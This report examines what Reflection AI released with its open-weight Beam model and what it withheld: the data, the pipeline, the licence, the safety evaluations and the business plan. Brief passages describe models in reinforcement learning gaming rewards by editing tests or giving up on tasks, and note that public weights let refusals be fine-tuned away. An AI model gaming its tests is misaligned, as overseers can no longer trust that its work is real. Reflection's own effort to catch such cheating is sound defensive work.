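# What Reflection AI means by "open": weights released, training data withheld

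## What did Reflection AI promise to release, and what has it released?

Reflection AI is a US company that trains large language models and gives away their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and change it. Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, former colleagues at Google DeepMind, started the company in 2024. Its first model, Beam, came out in October 2026, a year after Reflection raised $2 billion to build what it calls "frontier open intelligence". The company has given away much less of what went into making Beam, so it is hard to agree on what to call the model.

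*Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) called the model open-source when Reflection unveiled it on 5 October. The same day, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) called it open-weight, the term Reflection uses in its technical report. Knowing what a company has when it finishes training a model helps explain the difference between these claims.

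### What there is to release

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which runs to about 150 pages, describes how Reflection made Beam. The team gathered web pages, code and scientific text and filtered out duplicates and unwanted material. They then pretrained the model to predict text, using 23.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). This took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GPUs. Pretraining produced a base model, which can continue a text but has not been trained as an assistant. A further stage increased the amount of text the model could handle at once to a million tokens.

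After that, Reflection trained two copies of the model separately. One practised coding, tool use and similar jobs by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for good results. It made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. The other copy learned which requests to refuse. Reflection then trained a single model, Beam, to learn from both.

By the end, the company had several sets of weights, a huge collection of text and practice tasks, the software that ran all this, and a lot of knowledge about what had worked. It could publish any of these without the others.

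With the finished weights, a bank can run Beam without sending its data to anyone, and a researcher can probe the model for weaknesses. The base model matters mostly to people who want to do their own post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), because it hasn't yet been trained to follow the developer's choices about what to refuse and how to answer. The training data would let outsiders check what the model was trained on, for instance whether it included benchmark questions. If they also had the training code and enough GPUs, they could repeat the training run or change one part of it and see what happened. Documentation describes what the company did, but readers mostly have to trust that the description is accurate.

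The term "open-weight" covers only a model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models, defines them as systems whose parameters are free to download and adapt, a definition that doesn't mention data or code. In a "fully open" model, the weights, training data and training code are all public. The usual example is OLMo, a family of models from the US research institute Ai2.

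People disagree about which AI models count as "open source." *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published by Nvidia, a Reflection investor, traces the term to programmers in the 1980s who wanted anyone to be able to study, modify and improve a program. Source code is enough to do all of that. A model has no exact equivalent, since its weights are enough to modify it but far from enough to rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, therefore requires an open-source AI system to include the code and detailed information about the data as well as the weights. Many journalists and companies use the term for any model they can download.

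### From coding agents to open models

Reflection AI's first public statement, on 7 March 2025, set out a plan to first build a "superintelligent autonomous coding system" and then use it as a blueprint for all other work that people do on computers (Reflection AI, 2025). The statement did not mention open models. The venture firm Lightspeed did not mention openness either when it announced its investment that month, according to Turing Post (2026), an AI newsletter that interviewed Antonoglou. The company's only product from this period was Asimov, a tool from July 2025 that helped engineers understand large codebases.

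By October 2025 the plan had changed. Antonoglou, the chief technology officer, told Turing Post that the reason was technical. Reinforcement learning at the frontier needs a very strong base model, because the method works by rewarding successful attempts and a weak model produces too few of them to learn from. After Meta's Llama 4 turned out weak, he said, "the whole Western ecosystem was missing a powerful open base model". Reflection concluded that it would have to build the base model itself, and that the model should be general rather than specialized for coding.

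This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Anthropic had launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, so Reflection's original market was quickly getting crowded. The Chinese company DeepSeek had also shown how much attention a strong open model could attract. Some investors called Reflection the "DeepSeek of the West", a phrase that Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) attributes to the Wall Street Journal. Reflection also made a political case for open models. It argued in its October announcement, quoted in eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge*, that open models had to become good enough for developers everywhere to choose them, or a few firms would control the technology.

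### The promise of October 2025

According to Turing Post, Laskin told TechCrunch at the time of the funding round that Reflection planned to release the new models' weights for public use while largely keeping its datasets and full training pipelines proprietary. A training pipeline is the software and procedures that turn raw data and computing power into a finished model.

Reflection's own announcement that month sounded more generous: "We're building frontier open intelligence accessible to all." But "accessible to all" describes the intelligence, not the company's training stack, the software for pretraining and reinforcement learning. The announcement highlights the stack as something the company has built, without promising to release it. Adhimi describes the stack the same way in *Reflection raises $2B to build frontier open intelligence*. The announcement is therefore compatible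 with what Laskin told TechCrunch.

Çıtak (2025), in *Ex-DeepMind stars raise $2B for a new US open-source AI giant*, summed up Reflection AI's mission as a US-based open-source lab. Reflection has encouraged this reading. Its research page places its work in the tradition of Linux and the early internet and praises technology that is "accessible, forkable, and open to interrogation". Released weights are forkable, since anyone can make their own version, but they are only partly open to interrogation, because explaining why the model behaves as it does often requires data that nobody outside can see. Turing Post made much the same complaint in March 2026, saying that an open-weight policy was legitimate but that "open science" suggested something broader.

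Reflection had hoped to release its first model in early 2026. In March, its page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, had no public models or datasets. In June, Axios reported that the company was still training. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, gave a median release date of 25 January 2027 and a one in ten chance of a release before the middle of October. Reflection released the weights on 16 October 2026, about three months before that median date and more than half a year after its original target.

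### What came out with Beam

Beam is a text-only model with 501 billion weights, of which it uses about 23 billion for any one token. It is a mixture of experts, a design that saves computing power by sending each token to a few specialised parts of the network. The table below describes the rest of the package, combining *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) with later reports from Turing Post and Reflection.

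| Item | What it is for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights, standard edition | Running, studying and modifying Beam | Released 16 October |
| Compressed weights | Running Beam on less hardware, at some cost in quality | Released 16 October |
| Drafter model | Speeding Beam up: a small model proposes text and Beam checks it | Released 16 October |
| Fine-tuning recipes | Training Beam further on one's own data | Released 16 October |
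| Testing tools | Measuring how a customised version differs in ability and safety | Released 16 October |
| Serving configurations and low-level code | Running Beam efficiently with common software | Released 16 October |
| Self-distillation recipes | Letting Beam improve on its own output | Promised in October for "the coming days" |
| Iris Safety Evaluations | Testing what a model refuses and what it answers | Promised in November for the "coming weeks" |
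| Base model | Doing one's own post-training from scratch | Tested in the technical report; absent from Deutscher's account of the release |
| Complete pretraining data | Checking what the model read | Not released |
| Complete training pipeline | Repeating the training | Not released |

The compressed versions allow many more organisations to run the model. At sixteen bits per weight, a common format, 501 billion weights take up about a terabyte of memory. At four bits they take up about a quarter of that, which is still far too much for a laptop.

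The fine-tuning recipes are templates that a customer can use to adapt the finished Beam. A start-up that sells a coding assistant might use them to make the model better at a particular programming language. It could not use them to repeat the four weeks of reinforcement learning that produced Beam, which also depended on Reflection's practice tasks and a large system for running them. Deutscher's headline calls the templates "post-training recipes", which makes them easier to mistake for the training pipeline.

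It is unclear whether the self-distillation recipes have appeared since October. The base model is the more interesting gap. Antonoglou's whole case for the change of direction was that Western developers had no strong open *base* model on which to do reinforcement learning. Reflection now has a strong base model of its own, Beam Base, which it compares favourably with other companies' open base models in its technical report. If Reflection doesn't release Beam Base, outsiders who want to do what Antonoglou wanted to do in 2025 have to start from a model that Reflection has already post-trained. They can still do useful work with that model, but they can't easily separate the effects of their own training from the effects of Reflection's.

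The technical report is a large part of what Reflection has released. It covers the architecture, the methods for keeping training stable, and the peak learning rate to nine significant figures, in enough detail for another laboratory to learn from. It also describes some tools without providing them. For example, Reflection used its own parser to extract text from web pages, and the report explains why this parser is better than the public ones but calls it proprietary.

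Reflection largely did what Laskin said it would. It released the weights, withheld most of the rest, and added some tools he hadn't mentioned.

### Two licences in one week

Beam's weights are released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. It lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, and grants a licence to any patents that the contributors hold on the work. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, keep the existing notices and say which files they changed. The licence gives users no warranty and no right to Reflection's trademarks. It doesn't forbid any particular uses or require companies to start paying once they reach a certain level of success.

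Apache 2.0 covers what Reflection released but does not require the company to publish the materials it used to build the model. A model can therefore have a respected open-source licence and still fall short of most definitions of open-source AI.

The day before Beam's weights came out, Meta released a larger model, Muse Spark Open, under its own license. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes the Muse Model License as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that the license requires products built on the model to display "Built with Muse Spark Open". It also requires any company with more than $20 million in revenue to get a separate agreement with Meta before selling access to the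 model as a service.

A cloud provider with $50 million in revenue can sell access to Beam without permission, but it has to negotiate with Meta before selling access to Muse Spark Open. A large bank that runs Muse for its own staff would seem to escape the revenue clause, since it isn't selling access. The difference may be small for most users, but it is much larger for anyone who wants to build a hosting business on the model, because Meta can refuse or set a price. Beam is clearly more open on this point, although Reflection isn't the first US company to go this far. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0 in August 2025.

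### The safety check before release

A company that offers its model only through its own servers can change it, restrict it or switch it off. Reflection gave up these options on 16 October. Once weights are released, nobody can contain them, as *Beyond the Binary* points out, and others can fine-tune a model to get around its safeguards. The decision to release is therefore the last point at which the developer has full control, so how it makes that decision matters a lot.

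Reflection used its Open Safety Framework to assess Beam in four categories of severe risk (biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber offence and loss of control) and rated it "Limited" in all of them. Outside firms, including Gray Swan and Irregular, also tested the model before deployment.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* defines "limited" as "no material shift in the offense-defense balance attributable to the model", together with no material growth in the range of threats compared with similar open-weight models. This definition measures marginal risk, the risk Beam adds when people can already download its competitors, so Beam could meet it and still contain a lot of dangerous knowledge.

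The virology results make this concrete. Reflection gave Beam and twelve other open models 107 questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, written by virologists. A model got credit only if it picked every correct statement and no incorrect one. Human experts score 21.1% on these questions. Beam scored 52%, which tied it for third place. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was already public, scored 56.4%. So Beam beat the experts by about 31 percentage points and still got the lowest-sounding of labels, which makes sense only because other open models had done as well or better. (The test has limits that Reflection acknowledges. It measures knowledge, and a person with good answers may still fail at the bench.)

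There is a decent argument for judging models this way. If somebody with bad intentions can download GLM-5.2 today, keeping Beam off the internet would barely slow them down, and it would deprive everyone else of a useful model. But each release becomes part of the baseline against which the next company measures its own model, so a series of small steps, none of them "material", could add up to a large one. A fixed limit would avoid this problem, but a cautious company might then hold its model back while less cautious ones released theirs.

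Reflection refers to a "release threshold" in the introduction to its safety chapter, but doesn't specify there what result would make it withhold the weights. It also names no disqualifying score where it describes the method for the biological tests. In these places it gives only the definition of "Limited", which depends on the word "material". Two teams could look at the same virology scores and disagree about whether that word applies.

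This is common among AI companies. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which predates Beam's release, scored companies' frameworks on how well they defined the risk they would tolerate. All scored below 25%, and the study found that thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Meta announced that Muse Spark Open had met the thresholds its framework requires for release, and put the detailed results in a separate document.

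Reflection also reports that, in its own tests, Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. These figures are useful to a business that plans to offer Beam to customers, but much less so for judging the risk of misuse, since anyone can train the refusals away and the company has published recipes for further training. The risk from a model with public weights depends on what it knows and can do once the refusals are gone. In another of the biology tests, Beam's accuracy was 37.9% with refusals counted as failures and 39.8% with them excluded, so refusals had little effect on its measured ability.

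The company does not release all its products on these terms. In November 2026 it launched Laser, a tool whose AI agents search an organisation's systems for security holes. According to Dynamic Business' *Reflection AI launches autonomous penetration testing tool*, Laser is available only to verified organisations, and only for defence.

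## What does Reflection disclose about its training data, and what does it withhold?

Reflection has published a detailed account of how it gathered and filtered Beam's training data, but has not released the data itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states, for example, that code made up 35% of the data used in Beam's pretraining, and that Reflection discarded PDFs whose average text-recognition confidence score was below 0.8. The report doesn't name the companies that supplied the web pages, and readers can't check whether Beam was trained on a particular book.

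Reflection could probably look this up, because it compiled the pretraining text in the exact order Beam would train on it and tagged every stretch with its source document. Outsiders have to work from totals and descriptions.

### The mixture

Beam has a fixed vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. A common English word is usually one token, while a rare word may take several.

Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens but had only 13.7 trillion unique ones, so it repeated some of the data. For code, it had 3.65 trillion unique tokens and trained on 8.44 trillion, an average of about 2.3 epochs (full passes through the data).

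| Category | Unique tokens (trillions) | Tokens trained on (trillions) | Share of training | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.52 | 8.33 | 35.0% | 1.51 |
| Multilingual web | 1.67 | 1.19 | 5.0% | 0.71 |
| Code | 3.65 | 8.44 | 35.5% | 2.32 |
| STEM (science, technology, engineering, maths) | 2.69 | 5.68 | 23.9% | 2.11 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.7% | 0.77 |
| Total | 13.73 | 23.80 | 100% | 1.73 |

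Code and STEM make up 46% of the unique tokens but 59% of the training tokens, which fits a model built for coding and technical work. Good technical text is scarce, and repeating it is the simplest way to give it more weight. By contrast, Reflection used only part of the multilingual web text it had. The table shows that web text in languages other than English made up 5% of Beam's pretraining, which is useful information for a government that wants a model in its own language.

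The averages combine text that Reflection used in different amounts. Reflection sorted its English web text into twenty quality bands, dropped the bottom eleven, and repeated the best of what remained up to about twice.

### Where the material came from

Reflection got 245 billion web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive of the web, and from third-party providers it doesn't name. It took only a "high-value subset" of Common Crawl, and it doesn't explain how it picked the subset or what share of the pages came from the other providers.

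The code came from software repositories. Reflection removed files with restrictive licences but does not list the licences it counted as restrictive. When the same file appeared in several repositories, it usually kept the copy from the one with more stars and forks, the usual signs of popularity on GitHub.

PDFs, which Reflection calls "a large fraction" of its corpus, are harder to trace. Reflection spends several pages on the system that converted them to text, which has separate detectors for blank pages, endless repetition and pages that contain little except an index. It doesn't say in those pages where the PDFs came from. This may be the most important gap in the account, because journal articles, textbooks and reports usually circulate as PDFs and many are under copyright.

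Reflection gives no total for PDFs either, but a rough estimate is possible. Reflection calculates that a standard set of web filters would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text in its final mixture, or about 1.8 trillion tokens. That implies a little over 2 trillion tokens of technical web text, some of which counts as code. If the PDFs all fall under STEM, they probably account for between half a trillion and a trillion tokens.

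After pretraining, Reflection trained Beam on another 950 billion tokens in what it calls midtraining. Most of this was new material, weighted heavily towards coding and science. Reflection used other companies' open models to rewrite "real, licensed" sources, including advanced textbooks. For example, a model might turn a derivation from a research paper into an exercise that gives the context but not the result. Or it might rewrite the question from a technical forum thread so that it made sense by itself, then answer it without seeing the accepted answer.

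Reflection used many different models to generate part of Beam's training text so that no single model's habits would dominate, but its account of midtraining doesn't name them. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a customer who chose Beam as a Western alternative might want to know which models Reflection used.

Reflection used the last 100 billion tokens of midtraining to teach Beam to handle very long inputs. Half of this material was naturally long, such as books, research articles and whole code repositories. Reflection describes the textbooks from the earlier stage as licensed but doesn't say the same about these books. That doesn't show that it lacked permission, but publishers can't tell from the disclosure whether it had permission to use their books.

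### From 111 trillion tokens to 9.7 trillion

Reflection gives the most complete figures for its web text, with a total after each round of filtering. (These totals leave out non-English pages, which went through a similar process that Reflection describes in one sentence.)

Reflection first extracted the text from each page with its own parser and deleted exact copies, which cut 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents. It then sorted the documents by subject into maths, code, STEM and general English. Most companies apply general filters before any such sorting, but Reflection found that these filters discard a lot of good technical writing, perhaps because rules designed for ordinary prose wrongly reject pages full of equations or curly brackets.

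After sorting, Reflection had 111.0 trillion tokens. Three rounds of filtering followed.

1. **Near-duplicates: 111.0 to 52.7 trillion.** Web pages often differ from each other by only a few words. Reflection reduced each document to a compact signature based on its overlapping runs of tokens, used the signatures to find likely matches, and then counted how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one document into the other. If two documents were close enough, it kept the one it ranked higher. It accepted that this would delete some documents that weren't really duplicates.

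2. **Simple rules: 52.7 to 19.5 trillion.** These rules use features that a computer can measure cheaply, such as the length of a document, the share of it that repeats, or how often the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" appears.

3. **Quality classifiers: 19.5 to 9.7 trillion.** A classifier here is a small model that estimates how good a document is. Reflection kept the top 45% of the remaining English text, removed about a third of the STEM text and about half of the code, and left the maths alone.

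The way Reflection chose the simple rules is worth explaining, because another company could copy it. An AI judge scored a few thousand sample documents in each subject from 0 to 4. Reflection then rated each possible rule by its efficiency:

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{average score of the text kept} - \text{average score before filtering}}{\text{share of the text removed}}$$

If a rule removes a tenth of the text and raises the average score from 2.0 to 2.1, its efficiency is 0.1 divided by 0.1, or 1. Deleting text at random would have an expected efficiency of zero. Reflection looked at what the leading rules would delete, picked one, applied it, and repeated the search until no remaining rule improved the score enough to justify the text it would remove.

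About 9% of the tokens remained after all three rounds. The share was lowest for general English, at under 7%, and about a third for maths and STEM text.

The classifiers seem to be valuable. Reflection compared its English classifier with two public ones, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, on a sample of ordinary web pages. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Reflection's scored 0.95, FineWeb-Edu 0.66 and DCLM 0.60. This comparison isn't very fair, since Reflection's own AI judge supplied the right answers and Reflection had trained its classifier to agree with that judge. In a more convincing test, Reflection trained a series of small models on the same English web text and changed only the classifier that decided which parts to repeat. A model trained with DCLM's classifier would have needed about 35% more computing power to predict general web text as well as one trained with Reflection's.

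Filtering left 6.7 trillion tokens of general English, but the final mixture contains only 5.5 trillion unique tokens of English web text. Reflection also removed cross-source duplicates and documents that contained test questions, which might explain the difference, but it doesn't give totals for those steps.

### What an outsider still lacks

Outsiders lack both the documents themselves and the other items below. Deutscher mentions none of these in describing what came out with the weights in October.

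| What outsiders lack | What Reflection tells them about it |
|---|---|
| The documents | Totals by category and general descriptions of the sources |
| The suppliers' names | That it used "third-party providers" for web pages and vendors for practice tasks |
| The page parser | That it preserves maths and code that public parsers often damage |
| The final filtering rules | How it searched for them, and around forty features it measured |
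| The quality classifiers | How it trained them and how they scored |
| The AI judges' prompts | That people wrote them by hand, and what scale the judges used |
| The practice tasks for reinforcement learning | Roughly how many there were, what kinds of places they came from, and how it checked them |

Without the documents, nobody else can check Beam for contamination (test questions in the training data) or improve on Reflection's own check. For that check, Reflection split each test question into overlapping runs of 13 tokens and deleted any pretraining document that contained at least 30% of a question's runs. This catches a copied question even in the middle of a long page, but it could easily miss a paraphrase. Reflection admits that the similar check it used for its practice tasks can miss paraphrases and translations.

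The practice tasks may be even harder to replace than the text. Reflection collected several million and kept just under a million. Each coding task contains a working copy of some software, a description of the change to make, a reference solution and a program that tests the result. To build one, an AI agent took a real change from a repository's history, reconstructed the software as it stood before the change, and wrote tests that failed on the old version and passed on the new one.

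Then Reflection had to make sure the tests measured the right thing. A model in reinforcement learning will exploit any way of getting the reward without doing the work, such as editing the tests. For tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, Reflection gave an adversarial agent a catalogue of known cheats and discarded every task it could pass by cheating. Office work such as writing reports and filling in spreadsheets has no simple tests, so AI judges graded the results against detailed criteria. One of several quality checks on the synthetic office tasks rejected 58% of them.

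Reflection names seven open collections that contributed to its pool of software engineering tasks, but it doesn't list which of their tasks it kept. It also looked at open tasks for command-line work and found that they weren't good enough. It says the vendors' tasks were good but expensive.

### Could another company rebuild it?

A company with several thousand GPUs and a large budget could use the technical report alone to copy Beam's architecture, learning rate and proportions of code, STEM and web text. It could also download Common Crawl and follow the report's instructions for removing duplicates almost line by line.

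The company would first have to guess at the English web text. It wouldn't know which part of Common Crawl to use, and it couldn't get the other providers' pages without knowing who those providers are. It would have to write a parser or accept that a public one would lose some of the equations. It could repeat the search for filtering rules, but it would have to write its own prompt for the AI judge, which could lead the judge to favour different rules.

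The same problem affects the quality classifier. Reflection says it labelled several hundred thousand documents, chosen from a sample of 522 million, and trained a small model on the labels, but it doesn't define quality. For example, it tested its classifiers on well-written documents about taboo subjects, because these are easy to get wrong, but it doesn't say whether the classifiers were supposed to keep or discard them. Two sensible teams could decide this differently and end up with models with different knowledge.

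Once a company had ranked its documents, it could come close to Reflection's repetition schedule, because Reflection gives the number of quality bands it kept and the maximum and average number of repeats.

The company would know how to process the PDFs but would have to find its own. It would also have to choose textbooks, open models to rewrite them, and vendors for practice tasks. The vendors might sell it tasks similar to those Reflection bought, but Reflection built many of its tasks itself and revised them repeatedly as its model found new ways to cheat.

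A good team would probably end up with a strong model but have trouble working out why it differed from Beam. If the model did worse at maths, the parser might have damaged the equations, or Reflection might have had better PDFs. With the original data, the team could find out by swapping in one part at a time.

### What the law asks for

Two laws require AI developers to publish information about their training data. Neither requires them to publish the data.

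California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers that offer generative AI to people in California to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their website. The summary has to cover the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how much data they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, when the developer collected it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. The law has no exemption for open-weight models. It appears to apply to Beam, because Californians can download it and, according to Turing Post, can also use it through a free trial version of Reflection's own online service.

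Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. Many open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation rules but not from this one, so it should apply to Beam. The summary is supposed to name the main public datasets and the most important web domains that the developer scraped. The list of domains could be the most informative part for outsiders, but it is unclear how much of it Reflection would have to fill in, since the company says it got its pages from Common Crawl and other providers and doesn't mention a crawler of its own.

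Reflection's technical report already contains much of the information California requires, including the amounts and types of data, how the data was cleaned and the use of synthetic text. It is weakest on ownership. The chapters on pretraining and midtraining data don't name the web providers, give the dates of the web pages or estimate how much of the text is under copyright. Reflection says it filtered out personal information, but its description of the web data doesn't mention whether it respected website owners' opt-outs from AI training, which the EU template covers. A technical report can't replace the EU summary, because the summary has to follow the template.

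Thinking Machines Lab, another US start-up, has disclosed far less than Reflection about the training data for Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. Inkling has 975 billion parameters and, like Beam, an Apache 2.0 licence. Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the company's training data documentation and thought that two paragraphs summed it up. According to those paragraphs, Thinking Machines used publicly available content from the internet and public data repositories, and got some datasets from third parties. They give no proportions and don't describe the filtering.

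Reflection's report could help an engineer at another company build a better dataset, which the passages that Willison quotes couldn't do. But a writer or publisher who wants to know whether a model used their work learns almost as little from Reflection, which also relies on the open web and on suppliers it doesn't name. Thinking Machines is more direct on one point, acknowledging that its datasets include "content that may be subject to intellectual property protection", which is close to one of the questions in the California law. Reflection's chapters on pretraining and midtraining data contain no such statement about the web pages or the PDFs.

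## How does Reflection plan to earn money from a model anyone can download?

Reflection plans to give its models away and charge large organisations for help in using them. According to Turing Post, when the company raised $2 billion in October 2025, Laskin told TechCrunch that revenue would come from large enterprises building on the models and from governments developing sovereign AI (AI under a country's own control). Heath (2026) reports in *Inside Reflection* that Antonoglou described much the same plan in Davos in January 2026.

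### What is left to sell

Reflection AI's website describes a "full AI stack" in which the models and the software for running and customising them are open. The company also wants to build "AI factories", its name for data centres that run the software at scale, and "solutions", which turn that infrastructure into something a customer can use. The website doesn't specify which parts cost money, but the factories and solutions are the most likely candidates.

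TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI raises $2B to build the 'American DeepSeek'* (2025), a summary of an interview with Laskin, compares the plan to Red Hat, which built a large business on support for the free operating system Linux. The comparison may be the digest's rather than Laskin's, but the summary does say he thinks releasing a raw model isn't enough, because companies also need tools to evaluate it, customise it and build agents with it.

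Laskin urges these companies to own their AI rather than rent it. In *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile published by Reflection's investor Sequoia, he told Kosner that a company using a closed model is like a tenant whose landlord can raise the rent or limit what the tenant does. A bank that runs Beam itself can train the model on its own business and keep the same version for as long as it likes.

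The bank would still have to find machines to run Beam, adapt the model to its documents and check that the adapted version worked. It might well pay Reflection to do this, but it could also use its own engineers or another firm's. A company that gives its model away has to earn its money from services like these, without the regular fees it could collect by charging for access.

Ownership isn't cheap either. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has enough memory for the sixteen-bit version of Beam. Together AI's *Pricing* lists dedicated machines at $9.29 per chip per hour, so renting that server from the cloud company costs about $54,000 a month. The same money would buy about 45 billion tokens of Beam's output from Together's shared service. Customers who need fewer tokens than that each month will usually need another reason, such as privacy, to run Beam on dedicated machines.

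### Anyone can sell Beam

Reflection also runs Beam on its own servers for customers who don't want to run it themselves. Marshall reports that when the weights came out on 16 October, this hosted service was free in public beta and Reflection was still deciding what to charge. Partners such as Baseten, which also hosts models, set their own prices. Turing Post's updated profile still describes Reflection's service as a free beta with daily limits.

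Together was selling access to Beam by the end of November, so the model had a market price. The table compares Together's prices for Beam and some competing models, in dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Developer | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Reflection (US) | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) | $1.25 | $4.25 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | $0.30 | $1.20 |
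| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai (China) | $0.15 | $0.50 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | $1.40 | $4.40 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | $2.00 | $10.00 |

Beam's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't require Together to pay Reflection anything, though a hosting company might agree to share revenue in return for technical help. Reflection therefore can't charge much more than Together for access to Beam unless it offers something extra. Unlike Together, it has also paid to train the model. Reflection could release its next model under a stricter licence, but it can't revoke Beam's.

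Customisation may be a better business for now. Together lists GLM-5.2, but not Beam, among the models customers can pay it to fine-tune, although Beam's licence doesn't prevent Together from adding it.

Reflection's main argument on price is that Beam needs fewer tokens to finish a job. The company penalised the model for using unnecessary tokens during reinforcement learning. Antonoglou told Marshall that doing this naively produces a model that "will just learn to not solve the task", since giving up uses the fewest tokens. He said a very large amount of reinforcement learning solves this problem.

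A customer pays the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. At Together's prices, Beam would have to finish a task with about 42% as many output tokens as GLM-5.3-Flash to match its output cost. Reflection's published comparison of token use includes the older GLM-5.2 but leaves out DeepSeek's models, which are among the most obvious competitors on efficiency. A company that sells tokens earns less per task when its model uses fewer of them, so the savings help Reflection mainly by attracting customers.

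### Does withholding the data protect the business?

Keeping its training data and pipeline private might protect Reflection by making its next model hard to copy. This is an inference from what the company withholds. Laskin and Antonoglou have explained the business in terms of control, security and cost, and there are other reasons to keep training data private, such as copyright.

The inference makes some sense, because Together can host Beam but can't train an improved Beam from the same materials. If a Korean customer wanted a version trained on much more Korean, anyone could fine-tune Beam on Korean text, but only Reflection could redo the pretraining with a different mixture and everything else unchanged. Governments might pay a lot for that kind of retraining.

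Despite this secrecy, competitors can still build better models by their own methods, and several have. Beam scores 30 on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined measure of model ability, and ranks tenth among open-weight models, according to FutureSearch. The leader, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scores 46.

Competitors can also train on Beam's answers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training Inkling. The company has a similar business plan to Reflection's, giving away Inkling's weights and offering fine-tuning on its own platform, Tinker. The withheld data probably gives Reflection a head start on its next model, but withholding it is a weak barrier to competitors.

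### Customers and deals so far

The largest project is in South Korea. In March 2026, Reflection and the retail group Shinsegae signed a memorandum of understanding to build a 250-megawatt data centre, which would be the country's largest for AI. The Korea Times' *Shinsegae teams up with US tech firm* (2026) reports that Shinsegae would provide the land, power, permits and financing, while Reflection would provide chips, models and engineering. The companies planned to sell a "sovereign AI cloud" to Korean businesses and government agencies.

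Laskin said Korea would be able to "control, audit and evolve" this infrastructure on its own terms. The newspaper's list of what Reflection would contribute doesn't include training data, which an auditor would presumably want to see.

The companies agreed to set up a joint venture by the end of 2026. On 4 December, Edaily's *신세계, ‘아마존 창업자’ 베이조스 AI 기업에 투자…신사업 속도* (2026) reported that Shinsegae was still pursuing an AI data centre in Korea while investing in technology companies abroad.

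Shinsegae is also the clearest example of a named business customer. It plans to use Reflection's AI in six areas of retail, including ordering, pricing and inventory, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pursuing Retail Business with U.S. AI Firm Reflection AI*. Digital Today reports that Shinsegae halted talks with OpenAI.

In the United States, Reflection has an agreement to supply models to the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories for the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the department can customise the models for its own data, and that Reflection will use the department's computers. Laskin argued that scientists need to be able to take a model apart: "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model."

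This is another memorandum of understanding, as MeriTalk notes, and it doesn't make Reflection the department's only supplier. In August, the Department of Energy (2026) announced its own family of open-weight science models, with Arcee as its partner for the first one.

Reflection has also signed a deal with the Pentagon, alongside other technology firms, for the use of its AI on classified networks. Reflection AI's *Latest announcements* lists this deal and a May announcement by the computer maker Dell, which FutureSearch describes as a sales channel. FutureSearch sums up the Energy Department, Pentagon, Dell and Korean deals as "All memoranda, none priced". These deals show that important organisations are interested in Reflection, but not that any has agreed to pay it a specific amount.

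### The bill for computing power

Reflection has raised about $4.6 billion. Most of this came from a $2 billion round in October 2025, which valued the company at $8 billion, and a round in spring 2026 that reportedly raised $2.5 billion. Laskin confirmed in April that the spring round valued Reflection at $25 billion before the new money came in. The valuation had roughly tripled in six months, while Reflection still had no public model of its own.

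In June, Reflection agreed to rent Nvidia chips in SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre for $150 million a month from July 2026 to the end of 2029. Over those 42 months, the rent comes to $6.3 billion, the figure Quartz (2026) and others report, which is more than Reflection has raised in its history.

The total is a maximum, because either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice after the first three months, Axios reports. If Reflection had given notice as soon as it could, it would have paid for about six months, or $900 million. The clause limits Reflection's losses if it runs short of money, but it also lets SpaceX take the chips back with the same 90 days' notice.

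In July, Reflection agreed to buy more than $1 billion of computing power from Nebius, a cloud provider. Even if Reflection still had all $4.6 billion in July 2026 and had no other costs, the two deals would use up the money by about the middle of 2028. It would run out sooner because Reflection also has about 230 staff and had already been spending for two years.

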